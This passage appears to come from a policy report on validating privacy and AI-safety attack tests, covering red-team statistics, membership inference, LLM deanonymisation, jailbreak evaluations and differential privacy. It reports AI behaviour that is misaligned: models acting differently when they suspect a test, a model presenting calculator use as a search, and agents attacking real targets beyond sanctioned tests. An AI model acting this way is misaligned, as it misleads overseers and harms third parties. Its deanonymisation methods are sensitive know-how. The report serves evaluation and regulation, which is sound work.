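| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 to 1 | 460,514 |

A run on AdvBench that produces no harmful answers is strong evidence against a harmful-answer rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. At that lower rate, a model would still give about 1,000 harmful answers to ten million such prompts.

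The algebra is correct, but halving the rate is an arbitrary choice. If the safe model never gave a harmful answer, the ratio would be (1 − p_u)^n. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 520 clean prompts would then favour the safe model by 1.7 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 1. At 0.01%, they would favour it by only 1.05 to 1, so the result for rare harms does not depend on the choice.

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the evidence has to favour "safe" by 100 to 1. By Kaur's calculation, that takes 915 prompts without a harmful response if the harm rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

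The same formula works for a red team if p_u and p_s are the team's chances of breaking an unsafe model and a safe one. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, as in the earlier example, a failure favours "safe" by 9 to 1, the same ratio by which a success favours "unsafe". It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%.

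If the team breaks 90% of both, however, it fails on 10% of each, and the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1. A failure by this team is therefore no evidence of safety, despite its high success rate. The same is true of a team too weak to break any model. The weak team is the greater danger for a regulator, because every model it tests gets a clean report.

### Detection limit, bias and uncertainty

Tests that sometimes raise false alarms need a different calculation. Brännvall and colleagues work through an example in which a membership inference test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the tester checks 1,000 training records and the model leaks nothing, chance alone produces three or more flags in 8% of such tests and four or more in 1.9%. To keep the chance of wrongly reporting a leak below 5%, the tester therefore has to ignore any result below four flags.

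The detection limit is the smallest leak that the test would find with 95% probability. In this example it is about seven leaking records per thousand, provided the attack recognises every leaking record. If the attack recognises only half of them, the limit is between 13 and 14 per thousand, and if it recognises one in ten, the limit is 68. (These figures treat the 1,000 records as a sample from a larger training set, so the number of leaking records among them varies by chance. If they are the whole training set, four leaking records that the attack always recognises are enough.)

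Testing more records lowers the limit as a share of records but raises it as a number of people. With 100,000 records and the same rate of false flags, the tester needs 118 flags, and the limit is about 36 leaking records, or 0.036%. The test could therefore miss dozens of exposed people, even though the EDPB's standard applies to each person separately.

Bias is a systematic error that remains however many records the tester checks. Brännvall and colleagues cite an attack that compared a language model with a second one the attacker had trained. When the attacker's training data came from the same source as the target's, the attack identified 18.9% of training records. With similar data from another source, it identified 4.9% at the same rate of false flags. The lower figure may be accurate for an outsider, but it underestimates what an insider with access to the original source could identify.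 Bias can also exaggerate a leak, for example if the tester draws all the comparison data from one fixed pool.

Uncertainty is how much the result would vary if the tester repeated the test. The calculation above assumes the tester knows the rate of false flags. A tester who has to estimate it from another 1,000 records, and sees one false flag among them, needs seven flags instead of four, which raises the detection limit from 0.67% to 1.2%.

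### Averages and the most exposed person

A test can find a leak and still understate it by reporting an average. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) studied membership inference on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. With false flags limited to 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of all training images. The researchers then measured the risk to each image separately, using 20,000 models that were each trained on a random half of the photographs. The attack identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The images most at risk were unusual ones, such as a boat on land or people labelled "truck". In the hospital's data, the equivalent would be a patient with a rare disease and an unusual postcode.

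Aerni and colleagues also imagine a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. Its average score improves with more people in the dataset, but that one person has no protection.

Brännvall and colleagues summarise more recent findings that one good attack may not identify everyone at risk. Different attacks flag largely different records, and so do repeated runs of the same attack, so a patient who looks safe in one run may be exposed in the next. Brännvall and colleagues want test reports to include results for the most vulnerable records, but they warn that tests often cannot measure one record's risk precisely enough to rule out a real danger to that person.

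Averages can mislead in tests of AI safeguards too. A harm rate of 1% over 100 prompts could mean that each prompt works once in 100 tries, or that one prompt works every time and the rest never do. The second case is worse, because attackers can share the prompt that works.

Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model, for example, leaves this unclear. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal, and that one of these had disrupted the model in about half of its answers. But, as Kaur points out, it did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer.

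### Planting a weakness to check the test

To find out what a test can detect, testers can plant a weakness of known size and see whether the test finds it. The developers of Anonymeter, a tool for testing synthetic data, did this by mixing copies of real training records into a synthetic dataset. They checked whether the reported risk rose with the share of copies and was close to zero when there were none. For one of the tool's three attacks, the reported risk did not follow the share of copies on two of the datasets. A user could not have learned this from a low risk score alone.

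A method that works on one dataset may fail on another, so testers can also plant records in the training data of the model they intend to release. Auditors also use planted records to check mathematical privacy guarantees. If the attack finds only 10% of the planted records, its failure to find others means little. The planted records have to be as exposed as the records of the people most at risk. Aerni and colleagues used 500 photographs with random wrong labels, and the attack succeeded on these almost as often as on the most exposed image. This took 64 models instead of 20,000. When they used the 500 most exposed images, the success rate was only 63%, because few images were as exposed as the most exposed one.

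For a red team, the counterpart is what Kaur calls a positive control, a model that the developer already knows will give harmful help if someone asks in the right way. If the team cannot break that model, its failure to break the new one is weak evidence that the new one is safe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers break them.

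Other fields require validation. Under EU law, the manufacturer of a medical diagnostic, such as a blood test, must state the test's accuracy and detection limit, and the product must achieve them. EU rules on drug residues in food-producing animals go further and set a maximum error rate. A screening method may wrongly pass no more than 5% of the samples that exceed the residue limit.

Banks must compare the default rates their credit models predicted with the actual rates. Under US guidance, the people who check a model should be independent enough to challenge it. The international Basel rules on trading losses are based on how often losses exceeded a model's forecast in 250 observations. That sample is too small for any single cut-off to separate good models from bad ones reliably, so the rules include a middle zone in which the supervisor asks the bank for more information before acting.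 A regulator could do the same when an attack test is inconclusive.

Attack tests are harder to validate than blood tests or credit scores. A laboratory can check a blood test on a sample whose content it knows, and a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. A hospital that publishes a file may never find out that someone has identified a patient. Planted records partly solve this problem, but the tester has to assume that the records of real people at risk resemble the planted ones.

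### From hundreds of prompts to billions

A safety test may use a few hundred prompts, while people send leading models billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict failures at that larger scale, even when the test produced none. For each test query, the researchers estimate p, the probability that the model's answer would be harmful. This can be 1 in 1,000 for one query and 1 in a billion for another, even if the model refused both. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. The points tend to lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer.

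When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time. Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They also did not test forecasts for millions or billions of queries.

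The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as later ones, but attackers look for rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that forecasts will tend to be too low if users send such inputs.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by building an unsafe version of the model, adjusting its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the adjustment. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a success. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request, and harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders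 of magnitude.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outside testers can use because it needs only the model's answers. The method generates artificial prompts from a defined distribution and searches in stages for those that cause increasingly extreme behaviour, tracking how rare they are. Ordinary red teaming finds extreme cases but cannot measure how rare they are, because testers choose prompts they expect to work. Eshra and colleagues tested their method on excessively long or repetitive answers, not dangerous ones, and they stress that their probabilities do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

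OpenAI replays old conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) remove the old model's last answer, have the new model write another, and count how often it misbehaves. After the release, they compare the forecast with the observed rate, much as a bank does with forecasts of loan defaults. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

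The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially, the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

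The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI says it does not replace red teaming. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike a dataset, may notice that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among commercial models, the newest from each company scored highest.

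Traditional tests can be very easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

These results show what models can recognise when asked, but not whether this changes their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. But the tasks that look most like tests may also have the most obvious dangers, which could explain the difference. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be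 correct, but then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and did so.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that edited models' written reasoning. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, doing so changed their answers little or not at all. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers can't conclude from its reasoning that it was unaware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

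If a model behaves differently in tests, more prompts will not solve the problem. If it refuses every doubtful request whenever a prompt looks like a test, 3,000 failed attacks show only that it refuses in tests, and another 3,000 add almost nothing. A positive control may not reveal the problem either, because the deliberately unsafe model may not change its behaviour in tests.

The danger is probably smaller for claims about misuse than for claims about what a model does on its own initiative. A real attacker's request for help with a weapon may look as much like a test as a tester's request does, so a model that suspects a test would refuse both. Routine office work doesn't look like a test, so an agent's good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence of how it will behave when doing that work. Replaying real conversations helps with claims about what a model does on its own initiative.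 GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

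## Passed tests overturned by stronger attacks

Suppose a hospital ran a well-designed test on a file of patient records in 2020, and nobody could identify a patient. The result may no longer hold in 2026. Someone may have invented a better attack, or new outside information, such as a leaked list of admission dates, may have become available. The file's setting may also have changed, for example if its holder moved it to a less secure server. Tests of AI safeguards go out of date in similar ways, because attackers invent new jailbreaks or share old ones and developers give their models new tools.

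### Language models as re-identification tools

Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack needed a table of ratings and dates. Identifying someone from ordinary writing used to take a skilled person many hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this instead.

Researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

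A larger experiment tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Software compared summaries of the profiles and picked the 100 most similar accounts for each person. One language model then chose the most likely account or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and rated its confidence. When the researchers accepted only the most confident matches, so that 99% were correct, they found 45.1% of the people, while a version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. When they allowed 10% of the matches to be wrong, the language models found about 55%.

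The comparison with 0.1% exaggerates the progress, because the Netflix attack was built for film ratings but here it had to work from a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. A skilled investigator would be a better benchmark. Lermen and colleagues think the models use the same clues an investigator would notice and that the main change is the cost.

The success rates are probably also too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Everyone in these two experiments had publicly linked their account to their name, and every target had an account to find. A real attacker will often look for someone who isn't among the candidates. In a separate experiment with Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a matching account, an attacker could find about 9% of those accounts with 90% precision. People who write more are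 also easier to find. When the researchers split users' film discussions in two and tried to match the halves, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Removing names gives limited protection. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested AI attacks on 822 artificial interviews, generated from public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. The best five of 15 AI setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that the models could identify, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. That figure combines several attackers and excludes interviews that the models could not identify before masking. In 1,250 real, anonymised interviews published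 by Anthropic, Wen and Li verified only 43 matches (3.4%), though without an answer key they could not know how many they had missed.

Attackers can also return to old releases with new tools. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the Netflix records of 1,000 subscribers and a few ratings by one of them, which contained errors in the scores and dates. The agents had plain instructions and no specialised algorithm. The table shows how often each method found the right subscriber.

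| Ratings the attacker knows | Netflix algorithm | GPT-5 agent | Claude 4.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

For the algorithm with two ratings, Ko and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, 56.0%, but that version tolerated date errors of only up to 14 days, and the actual errors ran up to 21. The table uses the version that tolerated 21 days. With four or more ratings the agents gained little, because the old attack already worked almost every time. The bigger difference is that the attacker no longer has to design an algorithm.

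The same researchers went back to the AOL search logs, released in 2006. They excluded users who had searched for their own names and picked 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access identified ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. The researchers chose promising histories, so this one-in-four rate does not apply to the whole dataset. But 20 years after the release, these ten people could be identified cheaply, possibly with the help of web pages that did not exist at the time.

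Identification may not require an attacker. Ko and colleagues also gave agents pairs of sources about the same person, along with harmless analysis tasks that did not mention identifying anyone. Claude 4.5 made the correct link in 16 of 20 cases. This supports the EDPB's warning against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation.

### Planning for future attacks

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, an organisation must consider "reasonably foreseeable technological developments" as well as today's technology. If anonymous data becomes personal again because identification has become easier, the EDPB holds the controller (the organisation that decides how to use the data) accountable for any processing of it. A security incident can also make the data personal again, if anonymity depended on keeping other information secret and that information leaks. The organisation must then reassess the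 data and may have to report a breach.

The EDPB notes that AI may also make it cheaper to gather information scattered across public sources. The searches that cost $1 to $4 suggest this has already happened for people who have written a lot online.

The draft does not say how far ahead an organisation must look. By 2023, researchers had shown that language models could infer people's locations and other personal traits from their writing. An organisation that published interviews in late 2025 could therefore have foreseen that a model might identify the speakers, while AOL could hardly have foreseen this in 2006.

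It also recommends safety margins without saying how large they should be. Suppose a forum had tested its posts with the adapted Netflix attack, found that 0.1% of users were identifiable, and allowed for attacks that could identify ten times as many. It would have planned for 1%, but the language models identified 45.1%. A margin can cover gradual changes, such as faster computers or a more complete voter roll, but a new kind of attack can exceed any margin that still leaves the data useful. For detailed text about people, limiting who can see it is safer than publishing it and relying on a margin.

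### Adaptive attacks on AI safeguards

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack to beat it. If a developer tries 1,000 published jailbreaks on a new filter and all of them fail, the result is weak evidence that the filter will stop an adaptive attack, because the jailbreaks' writers were trying to beat older defences. An attacker can study how the new filter responds and adjust. Testers need enough time and knowledge of the defence to do the same. Even then, their result becomes less reliable over time, because attackers keep learning and the developer keeps changing the filter.

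The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards in partnership with leading developers. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

The effort needed to defeat some systems had risen sharply. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its experts defeated the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but they needed more than seven hours and a new attack to defeat the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

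Both systems failed, so neither developer could claim that its safeguards are unbeatable. The second could more plausibly claim that most novices would fail, provided experts don't share their jailbreaks. Seven hours of expert work is still a small obstacle for a determined group with the right skills. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, the time it takes experts will be a poor measure of protection.

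The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much weaker outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. A good result for one model or one kind of misuse is therefore weak evidence about another.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, compared four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI used several hundred thousand prompts, made by automatically combining known techniques, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all the domains tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

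This is consistent with AISI's record of breaking every system, because AISI's experts can invent attacks for a particular defence, while FAR.AI mostly measured resistance to combinations of known techniques. FAR.AI warns that its result does not certify safety, and that skilled attackers found ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The low prices are therefore the more reliable finding.

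Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after extensive internal and external red teaming, and within days it was disputing a claimed jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

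*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. The model became available again on 1 July.

Whether the bypass overturned the earlier tests depends on what those tests were meant to show. It refuted any claim that users could not get past the safeguards. But Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the bypass may have given attackers nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the other models, so others can check part of it. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not attacks that someone might design against the new filter.

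### Releases that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because users reached it through a service the company controlled, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot suspend the copies people have downloaded. Users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter. AISI also points out that the developer cannot patch a weakness in copies it doesn't host.

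Removing dangerous material from the training data may last longer, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning. A test of an open-weight model therefore has to let attackers retrain it, and the result has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model.

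Published tables are permanent, as Brännvall and colleagues point out, and open-weight models make old data releases harder to protect. A company could try to stop its own AI service from identifying people, but two of the five best setups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which nobody can withdraw.

Even on a controlled service, a model's refusal to name someone may not be enough to protect their identity. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, the share of correct identifications in their sample fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had retrieved it during its search. A tester who reads only the final answers would count these responses as successes, although the name may still be in the agent's records.

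Safeguards on a closed model can at least delay wider access to a dangerous ability. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a regulator should expect the delay to last months. Defenders can use that time to prepare, but a test passed at launch provides no evidence about the open-weight models that follow.

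### What should trigger a new test

A fixed schedule for retesting is easy to enforce but can be too slow. Fable 5, for example, needed a new safeguard within three days of its release. Scheduled retests work better as a backup for changes nobody noticed. An organisation should also retest after a new attack on similar data or safeguards, a leak of related information, or a change to the system or its users.

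Adding web search can increase a model's privacy risk even when the model itself stays the same. Kimi K3 confidently named someone in 12.3% of Wen and Li's interviews without search and in 39.4% with it, and over 90% of those names were correct in both cases. A developer that had tested privacy risks before adding search would have to test again.

Jailbreaks are reported too often for each one to justify a full retest. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with feedback from industry partners. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it.

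A jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools could do at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. That jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

A scale like this is useful for deciding how quickly to respond, but a regulator should not use it alone to decide whether to re-examine a test. Even a harmless jailbreak can show that the testers overlooked a whole kind of attack. If the developer's safety argument relied on that test, the developer needs to find out what else the test missed.

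Incidents can reveal gaps that outside attackers were not looking for. In 2026, several reports, including OpenAI's account of how its agent hacked Hugging Face, described AI systems attacking real targets when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. AISI responded with a new test for this behaviour and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. AISI simulated every target and switched off the model's cyber filters to see what it would attempt, so the result does not show how often the released product would make such attacks.

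A single incident does not show how often the behaviour happens, but monitoring can help estimate its frequency. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's tests and risks, reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A test of a few thousand prompts could easily miss behaviour that rare. However, monitoring counts only the misbehaviour it can detect.

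A hospital that has published a file gets much less of this evidence than a developer that can monitor its own service, so the hospital needs scheduled tests more.

Testers sometimes have to change their methods too. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. The agents had internet access because real attackers do, so the new restrictions could make a model look less capable than it would have under the old rules. Running an older model through the new tests would show how much of any difference comes from the restrictions.

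## Mathematical guarantees as an alternative to attack tests

A hospital can test a table only against existing attacks. A proof that limits what the table reveals about a patient, whatever the attacker does, also covers future attacks. Differential privacy, first defined in 2006, is the main example of such a limit.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is a property of the process that produces a release. Altman and colleagues show why the process matters with the example of a school that publishes 3.5 as a "representative" grade. Readers cannot tell from the number how the school chose it. If the school averaged all its pupils' grades, the figure reveals little about any of them, but if it used the grade of the first pupil alphabetically, it has published that pupil's grade.

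The definition compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one person's data. A process M satisfies it if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, which the publisher chooses. No result may be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it. The US standards agency NIST (2023) explains this by imagining that the person lives off-grid and nobody knows they exist. Any result of the analysis should be about as likely in that world as in the real one.

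Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose an attacker knows that 39 people in a hospital's data have a certain disease, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann Reyes is the fortieth. The hospital draws noise with an average size of 1/ε from a Laplace distribution (a common choice), adds it to the true count, and publishes 40.1.

With ε = 1, the noise is typically about 1, so a true count of 39 could easily have produced the figure of 40.1. That figure is 2.7 times as likely if Ann is in the data and the true count is 40, so the attacker's belief that she is in the data rises from 50% to 73%. With ε = 8, the noise averages only 0.125. The same figure is then 2,981 times as likely if Ann is in the data, and the attacker's belief rises to 99.97%.

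The definition limits the change in the attacker's odds to a factor of e^ε for any release and any attack, whatever else the attacker knows. The table shows how much the attacker's belief that someone is in the data can rise.

| Belief before the release | Highest belief after, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.97% |

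A publisher can therefore truthfully call a release differentially private even when the guarantee rules out almost nothing. These figures are upper limits, and an attacker may learn far less from a particular release with ε = 8, but the proof does not establish that.

The value of ε can also mislead. Some guarantees protect each record instead of each person, so a patient with eight admissions, each protected at ε = 1, is protected as a person only at ε = 8. The ε values of separate releases also add up. In NIST's example, ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each total ε = 1. Many guarantees also include a second parameter, δ (delta), a small probability that the limit fails, possibly completely. In a file of 10,000 patients, a δ of 1 in 10,000 would allow the hospital to pick one patient at random and publish that patient's whole record.

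Differential privacy, like the EDPB's draft, allows conclusions about a person that would be just as likely without that person's data. Brännvall and colleagues mention a harder case, in which members of a family have similar data. Relatives' records can then reveal something about a person even when the guarantee covers that person's own record.

### A mathematical version of singling out

*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019; journal version 2020) turns singling out, one of the EU's legal criteria, into a definition that mathematicians can test. In the definition, an attacker sees a data release and writes a description, such as "born on 15 March". The attacker isolates someone if exactly one person in the original data fits the description.

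No release can prevent isolation altogether. In a group of 365 random people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, even if the attacker has seen no data. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker's success with a baseline that depends on how rare the description is in the population. "Born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch, concert pianist" would almost never fit exactly one person by luck. An attacker whose descriptions are that specific and fit exactly one person 10% of the time must be learning them from the release. A process is secure under their definition if no attacker can do significantly better than the baseline.

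K-anonymity fails this test because it publishes specific descriptions of small groups. Suppose a file with k = 5 shows five women aged 40 to 44 from one postcode, all admitted in March with the same two rare diagnoses. The attacker adds a condition that about a fifth of people meet, such as a birthday in the first six days of a month. The longer description fits exactly one of the five women with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4, or about 41%. A description this specific would almost never fit exactly one person by luck alone. The attack works only when the published descriptions are this narrow, but k-anonymity software tends to keep them narrow so that the data stays useful.

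This attacker has not learned the woman's name and does not know whether the description worked. Cohen and Nissim reply that isolating her record can be a step towards linking it to other information. That is fair, but the attack is better evidence that k-anonymity offers no general guarantee than it is that these five women are in danger.

Differential privacy passes the test because a description chosen from a differentially private release cannot fit the people in the data much better than it fits the population. If δ is zero, the chance of isolating someone is at most n × e^ε × w, where n is the number of people in the data and w is the share of the population that fits the description. With 10,000 patients and a description that fits one person in a billion, a description chosen without seeing the release would isolate a patient about once in 100,000 tries. The limit is about once in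 37,000 with ε = 1, and 3% with ε = 8. If the description fits one person in ten million, the formula with ε = 8 gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit. The theorem describes what happens as datasets grow and descriptions become extremely rare, so it does not show that any particular ε is small enough.

The 2014 EU guidance that accepted k-anonymity was less sure that differential privacy prevents singling out.

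### Why the law remains unsettled

Cohen and Nissim consider protection against singling out necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, because the law also covers linkage and inference. Their model assumes that the people in the data are drawn independently at random from a population, which is not true of patients from the same family. Their definition also allows releases that are safe separately but unsafe together, such as one containing an encryption key and another containing a patient's record encrypted with that key.

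*Anonymization*, an article on the science of the subject, points out that differential privacy is a property of the process, wherever it is used, while legal anonymity depends on the data in its context. A file with no mathematical guarantee may therefore be legally anonymous for an institute that has no realistic way to identify anyone. Even the EDPB's No Record Isolation criterion differs from Cohen and Nissim's mathematical definition, because it checks for unique records in the released data instead of testing descriptions against the original data. A file in which every record matches four others on every column would meet the criterion but could still fail their test.

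The EDPB's with-and-without comparison comes closer, because its test is whether including a person's record makes an attacker's belief "significantly different". Differential privacy limits exactly this difference for every person in the data, but it leaves the regulator to decide how large a difference is significant. With ε = 1, a 1% suspicion that someone attended an HIV clinic could rise to 2.7%, which is nearly triple but still probably wrong.

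Brännvall and colleagues report that the EDPB's draft does not mention differential privacy, and they know of no data protection authority that has set values for its parameters. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), NIST's final guidance, offers only loose starting points. Brännvall and colleagues summarise it as reporting that an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and that people consider values below 1 reasonable. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and those near the top of that range do not always protect people meaningfully. NIST's 2023 draft was less strict, stating that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases.

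When NIST announced the final version of its differential privacy guidelines, it gave the example of a software vendor that promises its product will make re-identification impossible. A regulator who hears this promise should ask what ε and δ are, whether the guarantee covers a single record or all of a person's records, and what the total privacy loss is over all releases from the same data.

Without a proof, even a product designed around the legal criteria can fail. Altman and colleagues describe Diffix, a commercial system that Aircloak designed to satisfy the 2014 EU guidance. Aircloak stated in its marketing that the French authority had found Diffix met all three criteria. Researchers then showed that a user could perfectly reconstruct some of the personal details in the underlying data, and reconstruction was still possible after Aircloak changed the system to stop their attack.

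### Auditing a guarantee with planted records

A proof covers the process as designed, but a programmer may forget to add noise to one table or calculate ε incorrectly. Auditors look for such errors by planting records and attacking the result. They can compare the attack's score directly with the guarantee because, under the definition of differential privacy, an attack's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate if δ is zero.

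Suppose a hospital claims that it trained its disease model with ε = 1. An auditor invents 2,000 unusual patients, picks 1,000 at random and has the hospital add them to the training data. An attack on the trained model then flags 50 of the 1,000 planted records and one of the 1,000 left out. The rates differ by a factor of 50, which corresponds to an ε of 3.9, but the guarantee allows a factor of only 2.7. One false flag is too few to measure the error rate well, but even after allowing for chance, the result supports an ε of at least about 2 with 95% confidence. The hospital's software or its calculation is therefore very likely wrong.

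If the hospital had claimed ε = 8, the same audit would have found no error. A correct proof would set an upper limit of 8 on the leakage, and the attack would set a lower limit of about 2. The true value could be anywhere in between, because the proof's limit may be too high or the attack too weak.

For AI models, the gap between the proven limit on leakage and what attacks achieve is often large. The usual proof assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step of training. Brännvall and colleagues describe experiments in which attackers nearly reached the limit when they could choose the whole dataset and alter the training, but did much worse when they could not. Ganev and De Cristofaro add that getting close to the limit can require a model trained on only two or three records plus one very distinctive target. A model with a loose guarantee may therefore leak much less than the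 guarantee allows.

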